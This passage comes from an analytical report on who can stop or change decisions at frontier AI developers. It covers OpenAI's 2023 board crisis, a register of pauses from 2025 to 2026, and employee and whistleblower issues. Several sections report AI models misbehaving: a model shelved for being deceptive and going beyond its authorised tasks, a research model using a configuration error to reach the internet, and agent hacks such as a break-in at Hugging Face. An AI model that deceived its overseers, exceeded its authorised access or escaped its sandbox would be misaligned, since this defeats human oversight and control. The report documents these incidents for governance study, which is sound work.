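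Defenders of the second explanation can reasonably reply that OpenAI was in danger by Monday because hundreds of employees who had never seen the memo were threatening to leave. If the directors had shown them the evidence on Friday, many might not have signed the letter, and Sutskever and Murati would have had less to fear. Nothing in the record rules this out. Altman kept his job after Toner made many of the accusations public in 2024, but by then he had a new board and the company had recovered.

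### Did employees and Microsoft hold a veto?

The order of events fits the view that the employees' letter moved the board. Microsoft's offer came before the letter, the letter mentioned the offer, and the board settled a day later. But The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle on the Saturday to resign, before the letter existed. If the report is right, the letter cannot have been what first moved them. The threat of departures might still have been, because senior researchers had begun to resign on the Friday and the directors could see that others might follow.

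Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The staff letter attributed a similar remark to the board, so Sutskever is not the only source for it. The exchange suggests that the threat had less effect on directors who would accept the company's collapse. The veto worked partly because Sutskever would not accept it.

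Over the weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, as a way to survive a staff walkout. Sutskever was on a call with Anthropic's leaders and recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger, and the talks ended quickly. He did not know which side had approached the other first. In Emerson's terms, the board was trying to depend less on its own staff by finding another source of the same skills.

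Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but messages from the trial show how closely it was involved. In one exchange with Altman and Nadella, Lightcap estimated that paying OpenAI's employees for their shares if they moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. That was roughly twice the approximately $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. The people involved took the plan seriously enough to estimate its cost, though nobody knows whether Microsoft would have paid.

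In another exchange, Nadella, two other Microsoft executives and Altman discussed candidates for the new board. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, came up, Microsoft's chief technology officer answered "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. She did not join the board. That is consistent with Microsoft having a veto over who joined, but someone else may have objected to her, or she may not have wanted the job.

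The staff could get the dismissal reversed, but they could not dictate all the terms of the settlement. Their letter had demanded that every director resign, yet D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman had to accept an investigation. The old board evidently still had bargaining power, probably because it had the legal right to refuse.

The third explanation therefore fits the record best, and the second helps explain why so many employees joined in. On a decision map, the staff belong in the "can block" column for the chief executive's dismissal, graded "seen in use". Microsoft is harder to place, but it fits better under "depends on", because its offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, while the record does not show that it could have reversed the dismissal without them.

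The pending share sale may help explain why some staff signed the letter, but the employees' veto worked whatever their motives. Those who wanted to protect the sale, those who admired Altman and those who feared for their jobs would all have signed.

### Whether it would happen again

The 745 employees never carried out their threat to leave, so nobody knows how many would have gone. The dispute was also over a popular chief executive. A board that kept him but halted the release of a dangerous model might meet much less resistance, and some employees might support it. The case is even weaker evidence about Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes that elect the board. It is also well known partly because the removal failed so publicly. If a board quietly persuaded a chief executive to leave, or a staff revolt collapsed after a day, there might be no public record to compare with this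 case.

OpenAI has since changed several of the conditions. In March 2024 it added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations, created new board committees and set up a whistleblower hotline. These changes address the poor preparation and, to some extent, the lack of information. In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI wrote the nonprofit's powers, including the right to halt a release, into an agreement with state officials. A director who wanted to stop a model would now have a narrower and more clearly defined option than dismissing the chief executive.

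The restructuring did not make OpenAI less dependent on its staff. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that such employees are powerful because very few people can do their work, and cites Altman's return as an example. Changing the charter does not alter that scarcity. Microsoft's hold has weakened, but that is because later contracts let OpenAI sell its models through other cloud providers. Employees also have more places to go, since several rivals could hire large numbers of them.

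A vote to remove Altman would also be harder to win now. In 2023 the directors needed only four signatures, and three came from directors who held no shares and did not work for the company. Altman has been back on the board since March 2024, alongside directors who joined after his return, and a majority of them would have to vote against him before the staff had a decision to block.

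## Who stopped or changed decisions in 2025 and 2026

A lawsuit exposed OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but for most later decisions outsiders have only announcements, press reports and a few official documents. A mapper can use these to keep a register of known cases where someone stopped, delayed or reversed a plan. Each entry records what the plan was, what changed, who announced the change, who decided it, what triggered it, how long it lasted, and what evidence exists.

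The register needs separate columns for who announced a decision and who made it, because executives and spokespeople often announce decisions that other people made. A company's statement that "we" paused something doesn't show who decided. A case needs an official document or an on-the-record statement from someone involved to be included. Ten cases between May 2025 and early December 2026 qualify.

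### OpenAI's retreat on nonprofit control

OpenAI had planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. On 5 May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including the removal of a cap on investors' returns.

Who decided is clearer in this case than in any other in the register. OpenAI (2025) presented the change as the board's updated plan in a note signed by the chairman, Bret Taylor. According to Fortune (2025), Taylor and Altman both said the board had made the decision.

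Taylor and Altman also credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A month earlier, former OpenAI employees had petitioned the two officials to intervene. Neither attorney general publicly ordered a change, and the discussions were private, so outsiders don't know whether the officials threatened to sue or the board merely expected they might.

The attorneys general's consent clearly mattered, though. Both had said they were investigating the restructuring, and OpenAI completed it only on 28 October, after what it called nearly a year of dialogue with their offices (San Mateo Daily Journal). By then both had said they would not oppose it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). On a decision map, the board belongs under "must agree" and the attorneys general under "can block", graded "seen in use".

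After the May announcement, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI did not seem to have settled what nonprofit control would involve, including whether the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's directors or executives. A map entry completed in May would therefore have recorded the promise of nonprofit control without its terms.

### The order that switched off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The letter did not give details of the security concern. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted Anthropic's statement about the order.

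Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's order an escalation in its use of export controls.

The US government barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone. Anthropic may have had no choice. Remote OpenClaw (2026), a blog that summarised press reports, says the company could not verify every user's nationality. It also says that the order reportedly came from the Commerce Department, and that officials worried a way round the models' safeguards might help adversaries find security flaws. Commerce is a plausible source because it runs most US export controls, but the evidence is second-hand. The entry should therefore name the US government as the decider and mention the department only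 in the mapper's notes.

Paying subscribers were using Fable 5 again by 12 July. A reader of the developers' published approval procedures would not have expected that an official could take a model off the market in an evening.

### Anthropic's terms for the military

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

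The government's response went far beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

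Anthropic sued on 9 March. A timeline by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, records that the court temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March and that the government appealed a week later. In a second case, an appeals court in Washington, DC, declined on 8 April to pause the Pentagon's designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

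On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. She called the government's supporting record "slim". Soon afterwards Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have been relying on the designation at issue in the Washington case, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute.

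Three parties each controlled a different decision. Anthropic could and did refuse the two uses. Trump and Hegseth could cut off its federal business and threaten its trade with contractors. The judge could strike down that punishment, but doing so did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

Public accounts do not identify who inside Anthropic decided to refuse. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to protect decisions like this one, which was costly and closely tied to the company's mission. The trust may have supported the refusal, or the founders may have made the decision themselves.

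### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece. It described this a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

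On 7 August, after internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra and would slow the model's development. Its safety framework required this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first such commitment by a frontier developer over cyber risks.

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

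OpenAI published several thousand words about the pauses without identifying who ordered them. The posts describe what "we" did and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the published approval process, the decision goes to the chief executive or his delegate, so Altman is the person most likely to have ordered the pauses. But that is an inference from a policy, and the register is meant to record what people actually did.

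The government does not seem to have required the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration". Officials were still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies did not yet know who would review a model or how long the review would take.

The August post describes one power to stop work that is held by teams well below the board. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This power is classed as "stated" because OpenAI has not published how often the teams have paused an activity this way.

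A second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses. There is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI had to agree before it lifted the pause.

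On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

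Jain may have recommended the decision, made it, or only explained it. Press reports also differed on how final it was. Rai, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI had shelved its plans, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that the company had scrapped the release. OpenAI may still release a shelved model, so the entry should record that the October launch did not go ahead, without specifying for how long.

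### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that became public in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic also said in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

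Anthropic did not give exact dates. If the training pause began soon after the incidents became public, it was already under way while the company was publicly rejecting a slowdown. Whoever made those statements may not have considered a partial pause a slowdown, but the statements would still have misled outsiders about what was happening inside the company.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Axios had reported in the summer that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and that Dianne Penn, a senior product manager, called the company's approach "deliberately more conservative".

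The most recent case is from 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

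Amodei said the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He did not say who would have to be satisfied.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The criticism is fair, but the blog also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already written in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring lawsuits, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month.

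The board appears in Anthropic's entries only through the prospectus, which American law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign. At least a majority had therefore signed a description of the delay five weeks before Amodei announced it. Their signatures don't show that they ordered the delay or that anyone asked for their agreement.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay was announced. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the same close, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently did not object much.

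Meta's entry has the least evidence. In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He had a reason to mention the delay, since he was using it to argue that companies could restrain themselves. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so the delay probably could not have lasted against his wishes, whoever proposed it.

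### The register

The first table covers what people had planned and what happened instead.

| Case | Plan | What changed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's structure, May 2025 | End the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit kept control | Still in force |
| Claude Mythos, February 2026 | Release, on an unpublished date | Anthropic held it back, then released a safer version | About four months |
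| Military terms, February 2026 | Pentagon use for all lawful purposes | Anthropic refused two uses; the government banned it; a court ruled against the ban | Unresolved in September |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Continued sale | Anthropic switched it off for everyone | Less than a month |
| OpenAI's training, July and August 2026 | Train new models and release Astra | OpenAI paused some training and slowed Astra | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run |
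| Anthropic's training, summer 2026 | Training and outside evaluations | Anthropic paused some of both | Several weeks for the training |
| Meta's Muse, by September 2026 | Launch | Meta delayed it | Unpublished |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Train its most capable models | OpenAI paused | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release in October | OpenAI shelved it | Open |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start pretraining in November | Anthropic moved the start to January and paused some releases | At least six weeks |

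The second covers who was responsible and how outsiders know.

| Case | Announced by | Who decided | Trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's structure | Chairman and chief executive | The board | Talks with two attorneys general | Company statement; the officials' later consent |
| Claude Mythos | Chief executive, months later | Not identified | Apparently its cyber abilities | His post; a manager's interview |
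| Military terms | Both sides | Anthropic for the terms; the president and defence secretary for the ban; a judge for the ruling | Two uses that Anthropic excluded | Court order |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | The US government, with Anthropic extending the ban to everyone | An unexplained security concern | Company statement |
| OpenAI's training, July and August | OpenAI | Not identified | The Hugging Face break-in; tests of Astra | Company posts; White House comment |
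| Anthropic's training | Anthropic | Not identified | Two incidents | Company post |
| Meta's Muse | Chief executive | Not identified | Safety and security concerns | His remark |
| OpenAI's training, September | OpenAI | Not identified | A model reached the internet | Company statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, including its head of safety systems | Not identified | Test results | Company comments to the press |
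| Anthropic's next model | Chief executive | Not identified | No incident, according to Amodei | His essay; the prospectus |

Two other cases stay in the mapper's notes for now because the evidence for them is weak. The Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but that report relies on an unnamed source. In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT indefinitely after staff, investors and advisers objected, but *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) is a second-hand summary in a news archive. If better evidence confirmed the second case, it would be the only one in which investors helped to stop a product.

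### How often a board was the decider

Public evidence shows that a board made the decision in one of the ten cases, OpenAI's retreat on nonprofit control. There is no public evidence in any of the cases of a decision by Anthropic's trust, a safety committee, a cloud company or another business partner. The government required one of the changes, the suspension of Fable 5. In the military dispute, different parties decided different things. In the remaining seven cases, the evidence shows which company made the decision but not which person or body inside it.

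By the same standard, the evidence that executives stopped or changed decisions is also weak. Amodei and Zuckerberg announced several of the delays and probably ordered some of them, but the evidence would look much the same if a committee had insisted and the chief executive had then explained the decision to the press.

The only case in which a board is documented as deciding is OpenAI's change of legal structure. Such a change normally needs the board's approval, so the board's involvement is unsurprising. The other nine cases concern models and their use, and no board is documented as deciding any of them.

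The true number could be much higher than one. A board, trust or committee might have made the decision in all seven unexplained cases and might also have been behind Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which would bring the total to nine. A reader could also argue that the total is zero because the attorneys general left OpenAI no choice in 2025.

How much the silence about boards reveals depends on how often a company would mention its board's role. Let p be the share of such decisions that boards make, and q the chance that the company makes a board's role public when it has one. For the eight cases in which a developer made its own choice about a model or its use, the chance of seeing no board identified is:

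P(none identified) = (1 − pq)<sup>8</sup>

Suppose boards make 30% of these decisions. The chance that none of the eight cases would show a board making the decision is 8% if companies disclose the board's role nine times out of ten, and 61% if they disclose it one time in five. This calculation treats the cases as independent, which they are not, since seven of the eight come from two companies. But it shows that we can learn little from the register about how often boards decide unless companies usually disclose the board's role.

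If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had stopped a model, the company would have had some reason to say so, because it has faced years of criticism that its nonprofit is too weak. But the committee keeps its work confidential. In an Associated Press interview carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release.

The evidence slightly favors the view that executives made most of these decisions, at least at OpenAI. It is too weak to justify writing "never used" beside the committee's veto on a decision map, so "stated" is still the right grade.

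### Vetoes that leave no public record

A register like this misses most refusals that stay inside a company. If a safety committee had privately told OpenAI's managers that it would not accept a model, and they had dropped the model before announcing a date, no outsider would have noticed a change of plan. Outsiders would also miss plans that managers dropped because they expected a refusal, and questions that were kept off the agenda. A respected board may produce more of these quiet vetoes than a weak one.

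Some of these decisions nearly stayed hidden. Outsiders learned from Amodei's October post how much of its lead Anthropic thought it had given up by holding Mythos back. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion, the fusion company Altman backs, became public only because people talked to a newspaper. If OpenAI's monitoring teams have stopped training runs after waiting 30 minutes for an explanation, those stops are missing from this section.

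Publicity creates an opposite bias, because developers choose which pauses to announce and have good reason to announce those that make them look careful. Anthropic's pretraining delay first appeared among the risks in a document for investors, and an essay for the public later presented it as an example of responsible leadership. Developers would be less likely to publicize a pause that revealed an embarrassing failure or that staff ignored. The register also leaves out releases that went ahead over somebody's objection, so it can't show how often attempts to stop a model failed.

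Nine of the ten cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. None come from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI or the Chinese developers, which may stop less work, disclose less, or get less attention from reporters. Counting pauses would therefore be a poor way to rank the developers by caution.

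## What employees and former employees report

Employees could fill many gaps in the register by naming who made each decision. Some have talked to reporters, testified in court or published their reasons for leaving, but nobody has published a representative survey of the developers' staff. These accounts are therefore better evidence about particular events than about what employees in general think.

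### Asking insiders who matters

In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter published a study of who ran Atlanta. He collected the names of more than 175 prominent people, then asked 14 judges who knew the city to pick the most influential, which gave him a list of 40. He interviewed 27 of them and asked whom they would choose to lead a major project. They named mostly businessmen and few elected officials. Social scientists call this the reputational method.

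Raymond Wolfinger, who had worked with Dahl in New Haven, objected in 1960 that Hunter had measured reputation rather than power. Informants may mistake wealth or a title for influence, or repeat what everyone else believes. Asking for the city's top leaders also assumes that one group leads on everything, but Dahl had found that different people led on different issues.

A mapper can reduce these problems by asking about one decision at a time and comparing the lists that different groups give:

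Overlap = names on both lists ÷ names on either list

Suppose a group of safety researchers and a group of product managers each name ten people who can delay a release, and four of the 16 different names (25%) appear on both lists. With so little overlap, each group probably sees only part of the process. A high overlap would be more encouraging, but it could also mean that both groups had read the same press profiles. The mapper should then check whether the people named changed any of the last few releases.

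Nobody seems to have published a reputational study of a frontier developer.

### Interviews and surveys

The most careful interview study that includes developers' staff, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), is about the future of AI research rather than who holds power. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 (about 14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four others used to. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts.

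Twenty interviewees gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Interviewees thought competition and scarce computing power would push companies towards secrecy, while the need for revenue and investment would push them towards release. These answers suggest what to look for in the "depends on" column. They don't show who would make the decision, and the sample of eleven current and former insiders is too small to compare companies.

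The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, has surveyed staff at AI developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said 55% of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. About half doubted their own ability to judge whether a risk was serious, and none was confident that the government would understand or act on a concern. AIWI recruited people through its own contacts and an open call. The open call has no response rate and probably attracted people who already cared about whistleblowing.

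AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to employees of six developers, and has promised a report. The survey includes questions about trivial details that only insiders should know, to screen out impostors. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, so the results may be of little use for mapping power within any one of them.

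*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. This is the most striking survey figure but also among the weakest, because "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of a dozen frontier developers. The survey is useful for choosing interview questions, but a mapper should not apply its percentages to OpenAI or Anthropic.

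### What people say when they leave

Some resignation statements help a mapper much more than others. Jan Leike complained in 2024 that his team was short of computing power, a specific resource that specific managers controlled. The economist Tom Cunningham accused OpenAI of turning his research team into a "propaganda arm", and a mapper could follow this up by asking which findings the company held back and who gave the order. According to ABC Money's *The AI Safety Expert Who Leaked OpenAI’s Darkest Internal Report* (2026), a second-hand account, Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over the risks of advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, gave interviewers less to start from when he resigned the same month, writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

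*The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups published in June 2025, collects many such complaints, along with court documents and press reports. It is a useful index, but researchers should trace each complaint to the person who first made it, because several entries may rely on the same witness. In 2023, two directors' beliefs about GPT-4 Turbo may also have relied on a single witness.

More recent testimony comes mainly from unnamed people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described disagreement over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models or even stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements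 that could slow releases. The article is good evidence that the debate was happening, but it does not identify who would settle it.

Employees who speak out differ from those who don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are seriously worried about its decisions. If one in ten of the worried employees and one in a hundred of the others talk to a reporter, the reporter hears from 28 people. Twenty of them, or 71%, are worried, compared with 20% of all employees.

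Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has interviewed current and former staff of AI developers on video. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative because it used its own contacts and reached too many safety researchers. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Several interviewees discussed human extinction openly. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggested extinction was not their main worry. That survey covered the whole field, so it can't show what the developers' staff think either.

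Who chooses to speak matters less when the report is about a particular event. If an employee has a dated message in which an executive overruled the safety team, the message is good evidence however unusual the employee's opinions are. Former employees have less to lose than current ones and can often speak more freely, but they know less about recent decisions. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

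### What keeps people silent

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents containing similar powers. His signature proves that he had formal authority over the terms, though he may not have read them. OpenAI removed the provision that month and released most former employees from their promises. Former staff who gave accounts before then may therefore have left out criticism they were afraid to publish.

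Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, known as "Right to Warn", complaining that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories asked developers to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism.

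Employees may also fear that colleagues will recognise them. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious problems to report them. If five people attended a meeting, an anonymous account of it may identify the source. One person told AIWI that they expected subtle consequences, which would be harder to prove than dismissal.

Some employees don't know enough about who makes decisions to report on it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a former OpenAI employee describing secrecy so strict that he often couldn't tell the person beside him what he was working on. Anyone mapping who holds power should ask insiders which decisions they saw themselves, since even a senior researcher may know about another team only through rumour.

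Companies could make reporting easier by publishing their procedures. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports that only one of six developers, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy when AIWI began campaigning for publication in 2025. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Anthropic planned to publish its own. It also reports that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint.

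### What whistleblower law protects

American whistleblower law usually protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. That left a gap at AI developers, where building a dangerous model may be legal. The advocacy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* objected that staff had to rely on uneven state laws or present their concerns as securities issues. Koch describes a Google employee who gained protection partly because an internal email had used the word "fraud".

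Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that protecting whistleblowers would help governments learn about risks and enforce the law without placing heavy burdens on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of this protection. It covers certain employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and report on its use to their officers and directors every quarter.

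SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who buys chips and learns that managers skipped a test may not qualify. The protections apply to reports made to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Most public testimony about who holds power therefore comes through channels that the law does not cover.

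Protection elsewhere is uneven. Members of Congress have proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Koch recommends getting legal advice before speaking to anyone, because the order of steps can matter. For example, someone who goes to the press before reporting to the US markets regulator may lose the right to a financial reward.

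### When employees can change a decision

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change the organisation from within, which he called "voice". Managers have more reason to listen to complaints if the people making them might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving nobody to complain. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries and the service stayed bad.

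AI researchers have unusually good opportunities for both. According to a technologist cited in the Brookings commentary, perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and some earned $5 million or more a year. In Emerson's terms, a developer depends heavily on people it can't replace. But individuals have limited power because executives control the enormous budgets that training requires and can usually find someone else to do the work. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together for an employer that had offered to hire them.

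A joint threat is hard to organise because each person wants to know what the others will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can change what the whole group does. In a version of his example, one employee out of 100 would resign over an unsafe release whatever the others did. A second would resign if one person already had, a third if two had, and so on, until all 100 had left. If the second employee instead waited for two others to go, only one person would leave. An outsider who saw that single resignation could not tell that the whole team had come close to leaving.

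Open letters can help employees learn where their colleagues stand. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one urging limits on military AI. They thought the government was pressuring each company by making it fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

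Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 also prompted discussion at other companies. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a republished New York Times article, draws on interviews with a dozen employees at several developers. Six said some staff were now urging executives to pause. Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced a group to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and encouraged those who stayed to use their leverage.

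Four days after Coxon left, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Staff pressure may have influenced him, but Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down or pause, so Coxon's departure may have affected the essay's timing more than its argument.

### The letter of July 2026

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technical methods and rules, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks leaving out that request let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was or when to act.

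Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei. The number of signatories soon rose to 1,324.

OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI development, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, in a statement quoted by Metz and Ghaffary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

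The letter is weak evidence that employees can overrule their managers, because some of those managers had signed it, its request was addressed to the government, and it required no developer to give up a release or a training run. It is useful for mapping power because it identifies more than a thousand people who have taken a public position, some of whom might agree to an interview.

### Whether employees will keep their leverage

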